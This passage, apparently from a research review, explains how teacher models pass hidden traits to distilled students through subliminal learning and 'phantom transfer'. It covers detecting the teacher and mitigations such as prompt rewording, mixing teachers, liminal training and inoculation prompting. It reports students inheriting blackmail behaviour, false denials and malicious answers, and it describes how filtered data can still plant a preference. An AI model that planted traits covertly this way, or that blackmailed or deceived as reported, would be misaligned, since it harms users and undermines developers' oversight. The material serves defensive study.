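If a developer doesn't disclose which teacher a student was trained on, identifying the teacher at least suggests which traits to test for. Wadhwa and colleagues trained each GPT-2 student on answers from one of five teachers, then tried to identify the teacher from the sequences of parts of speech the student tended to use. Their classifier was right 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing.

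*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* gets much better results by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. For each candidate teacher, the method calculates how much better the student predicts that teacher's answers than the earlier version does. Suppose the student's loss is 0.50 on teacher A's answers and 0.60 on teacher B's, while the earlier version's losses are 0.52 and 0.90. The student predicts A's answers better, but its loss has fallen by only 0.02 on A's answers and by 0.30 on B's, so B is more likely to be the teacher.

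In controlled tests with four candidate teachers, the method identified the right teacher for all 19 students. For students of GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-8B, the student's own loss never identified the teacher. In one set of tests, the comparison worked after a student had trained on 32 examples.

The method failed completely for students of R1 when the researchers used R1's final answers without its reasoning. This is a serious problem for using the method with commercial models that hide or summarize their reasoning.

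It is also harder to decide whether the list of candidates includes the teacher at all. When the researchers set the threshold for this decision using students of other teachers and then removed the true teacher from the list, the method wrongly identified another model in 5 of 19 cases. It made no such mistakes when they set the threshold using other students of the same teachers. An accusation of distillation therefore needs more evidence when it involves a teacher the method has not been calibrated on.

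The paper also applied the method to QwQ-32B, one of Olmo 3 Think's teachers. R1 was the most likely teacher of QwQ-32B, though the paper treats this result as preliminary. If it is correct, QwQ-32B was trained on outputs from R1, another of Olmo 3 Think's teachers, so using both provides less variety than it seems to.

### Rewording the prompts

Replacing the teacher's answers to the most relevant prompts can override a visible trait or one that comes from related behaviour. Doing so requires knowing which prompts matter, so researchers have also looked for remedies that work on a whole dataset.

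One easy way to reduce an inherited trait is to reword the prompts and keep the teacher's answers. Schrodi and colleagues report that even small changes in wording usually suppress subliminal learning. This may be because the teacher would have generated slightly different digits for the new wording, so the answers no longer fit its preference as closely.

Rewording was less reliable in Yanagisawa and colleagues' tests with mathematics solutions, where many students still acquired the teacher's preference. But the team reworded only the standard instructions that followed each mathematics question, not the question itself, so the test may underestimate how well rewording works. Rewording prompts can only address the hidden route, because the student still trains on the answers even if they are anxious or deferential.

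### Using a different teacher, or several

Using a teacher with a different base model from the student's largely prevents hidden traits from passing through number lists, but it offers little protection when the student trains on prose or on the teacher's probabilities.

Feng and colleagues describe a related effect called *phantom transfer*. A teacher model is instructed to prefer something, such as the United Kingdom, and then answers ordinary questions. A filter removes the answers that refer to the preferred thing, but a student trained on the rest can still pick up the preference, even if it has a different base model. Later work found that people and language models could often identify subtle traces in the remaining answers by reading them. Reading the data more carefully might therefore help with prose, but it wouldn't with lists of numbers.

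Mixing answers from several teachers is another option. Schrodi and colleagues combined data from Qwen and Gemma teachers that had the same preference, and this usually suppressed subliminal learning. Both teachers had the preference, so the second wasn't simply adding neutral data. Presumably the preference affects the digits in each model's number lists differently, so the two sets don't reinforce each other. With prose, two teachers that share a visible trait would probably reinforce it.

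Any additional teacher also brings its own traits. Training on Qwen3.5-9B's answers to roleplay prompts greatly reduced blackmail in Nemotron, but the same Qwen model passed on false denials about China to a Llama student. Developers therefore have to do the extra work of running the same trait tests on every teacher they add. Mixing teachers may also dilute a trait without removing it. Date confusion rose roughly in proportion to the share of answers that came from Gemini, so a student that got half its training answers from Gemini would probably still show some of it.

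### Liminal training

*Liminal training* changes how the student learns and leaves the data alone. Yanagisawa and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the student's predictions close to those of the untrained model:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, t) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \lambda(t)\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\theta_0} \parallel \pi_\theta).$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the student's starting weights and $t$ is how far training has progressed. The team computes the divergence at temperature 2 and rescales it. The penalty's weight $\lambda$ stays at 1 for the first of three passes over the data and then falls steadily to zero. This schedule is meant to block the trait early in training, then give the student time to learn the task.

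The team tested five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with teachers that preferred various animals. The table gives average changes from the untrained model, in percentage points.

| Measure | Control students | Ordinary SFT | Liminal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal's probability, number lists | 0.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| Animal's probability, mathematics solutions | −0.2 | +3.3 | +0.9 |
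| The same, Gemma 3 4B only | 0.0 | +13.3 | +4.1 |
| Mathematics score | +25.2 | +23.0 | +22.2 |

Liminal training reduces mathematics performance only slightly on average, but the drop was 7.3 points for Llama 3 8B. Its benefit in the mathematics experiment comes mostly from Gemma. In the other four models, ordinary SFT raised the animal's probability by an average of only 0.8 points, so there was little increase to prevent. Liminal training also uses more memory and requires an extra calculation at every step.

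This method did better than the alternatives tested. Freezing some of the student's layers reduced transfer only partly, and freezing more layers did more harm to its performance in mathematics. Ending training once the student's predictions on unseen examples stopped improving, usually near the end of the first pass through the training data, didn't keep the student from acquiring the preference.

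Liminal training may also help with visible traits, though the team tested this on only one model and one trait. They trained a Qwen student on mathematics solutions written in French, then asked it questions in English. During ordinary SFT, an average of 74.6% of its answers were in French. With liminal training the figure was 5.5%, the same as before training, but the mathematics score fell from 59.1% to 51.8%. Removing the penalty after the first pass gave a better compromise, with 7.3% of answers in French and a mathematics score of 56.4%.

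Kitkana and Arora used a version of liminal training as the penalty in their digit classifier, and it failed to stop the transfer. The penalty slowed learning of the trait at first, but learning sped up again as the penalty weakened. They suggest that the method only delays the trait, which could make it look effective.

This is a reason for caution about the language-model results, because Yanagisawa and colleagues average the trait over all of training. A trait that appears late lowers that average even if it is just as strong at the end. A delay can't explain the French result, since the average stayed at its starting level, but it could explain part of the improvement in Gemma. However, the digit classifier starts from random weights, so holding it near its first predictions preserves nothing useful. The method's failure in the classifier therefore doesn't show that it fails in a pretrained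 model.

Other ways of keeping a student close to its starting point can make it inherit more. When Feng and colleagues penalized the size of the weight changes, students trained with high-rank LoRA acquired preferences that they otherwise barely picked up. The team suggests that the penalty discourages memorizing individual lists and so favours the simpler change of adopting the preference.

The team also found more transfer when it strengthened the penalty in DPO, which limits changes in predictions, so the problem is not confined to penalties on weights. The timing of the penalty may matter, or the difference between DPO and SFT, but neither team compared the two methods directly.

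### Removing a known trait

A developer who knows what the trait is can use more precise remedies. Liu and colleagues, for example, penalized movement in the trait's direction, which sharply reduced malicious answers with little loss of accuracy on the main task. This result is better evidence about harmful traits than the liminal-training experiments, because Yanagisawa and colleagues couldn't reliably get misalignment to transfer.

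*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* also describes *inoculation prompting*, in which the developer adds an instruction that produces the trait to the student's training prompts. The instruction then accounts for the teacher's behaviour, so training puts less pressure on the student to adopt the trait. If the teacher loves owls, then during training the developer tells the student to love owls, and afterwards leaves the instruction out. This takes almost no extra work, but the developer needs to know what to write in the prompt.
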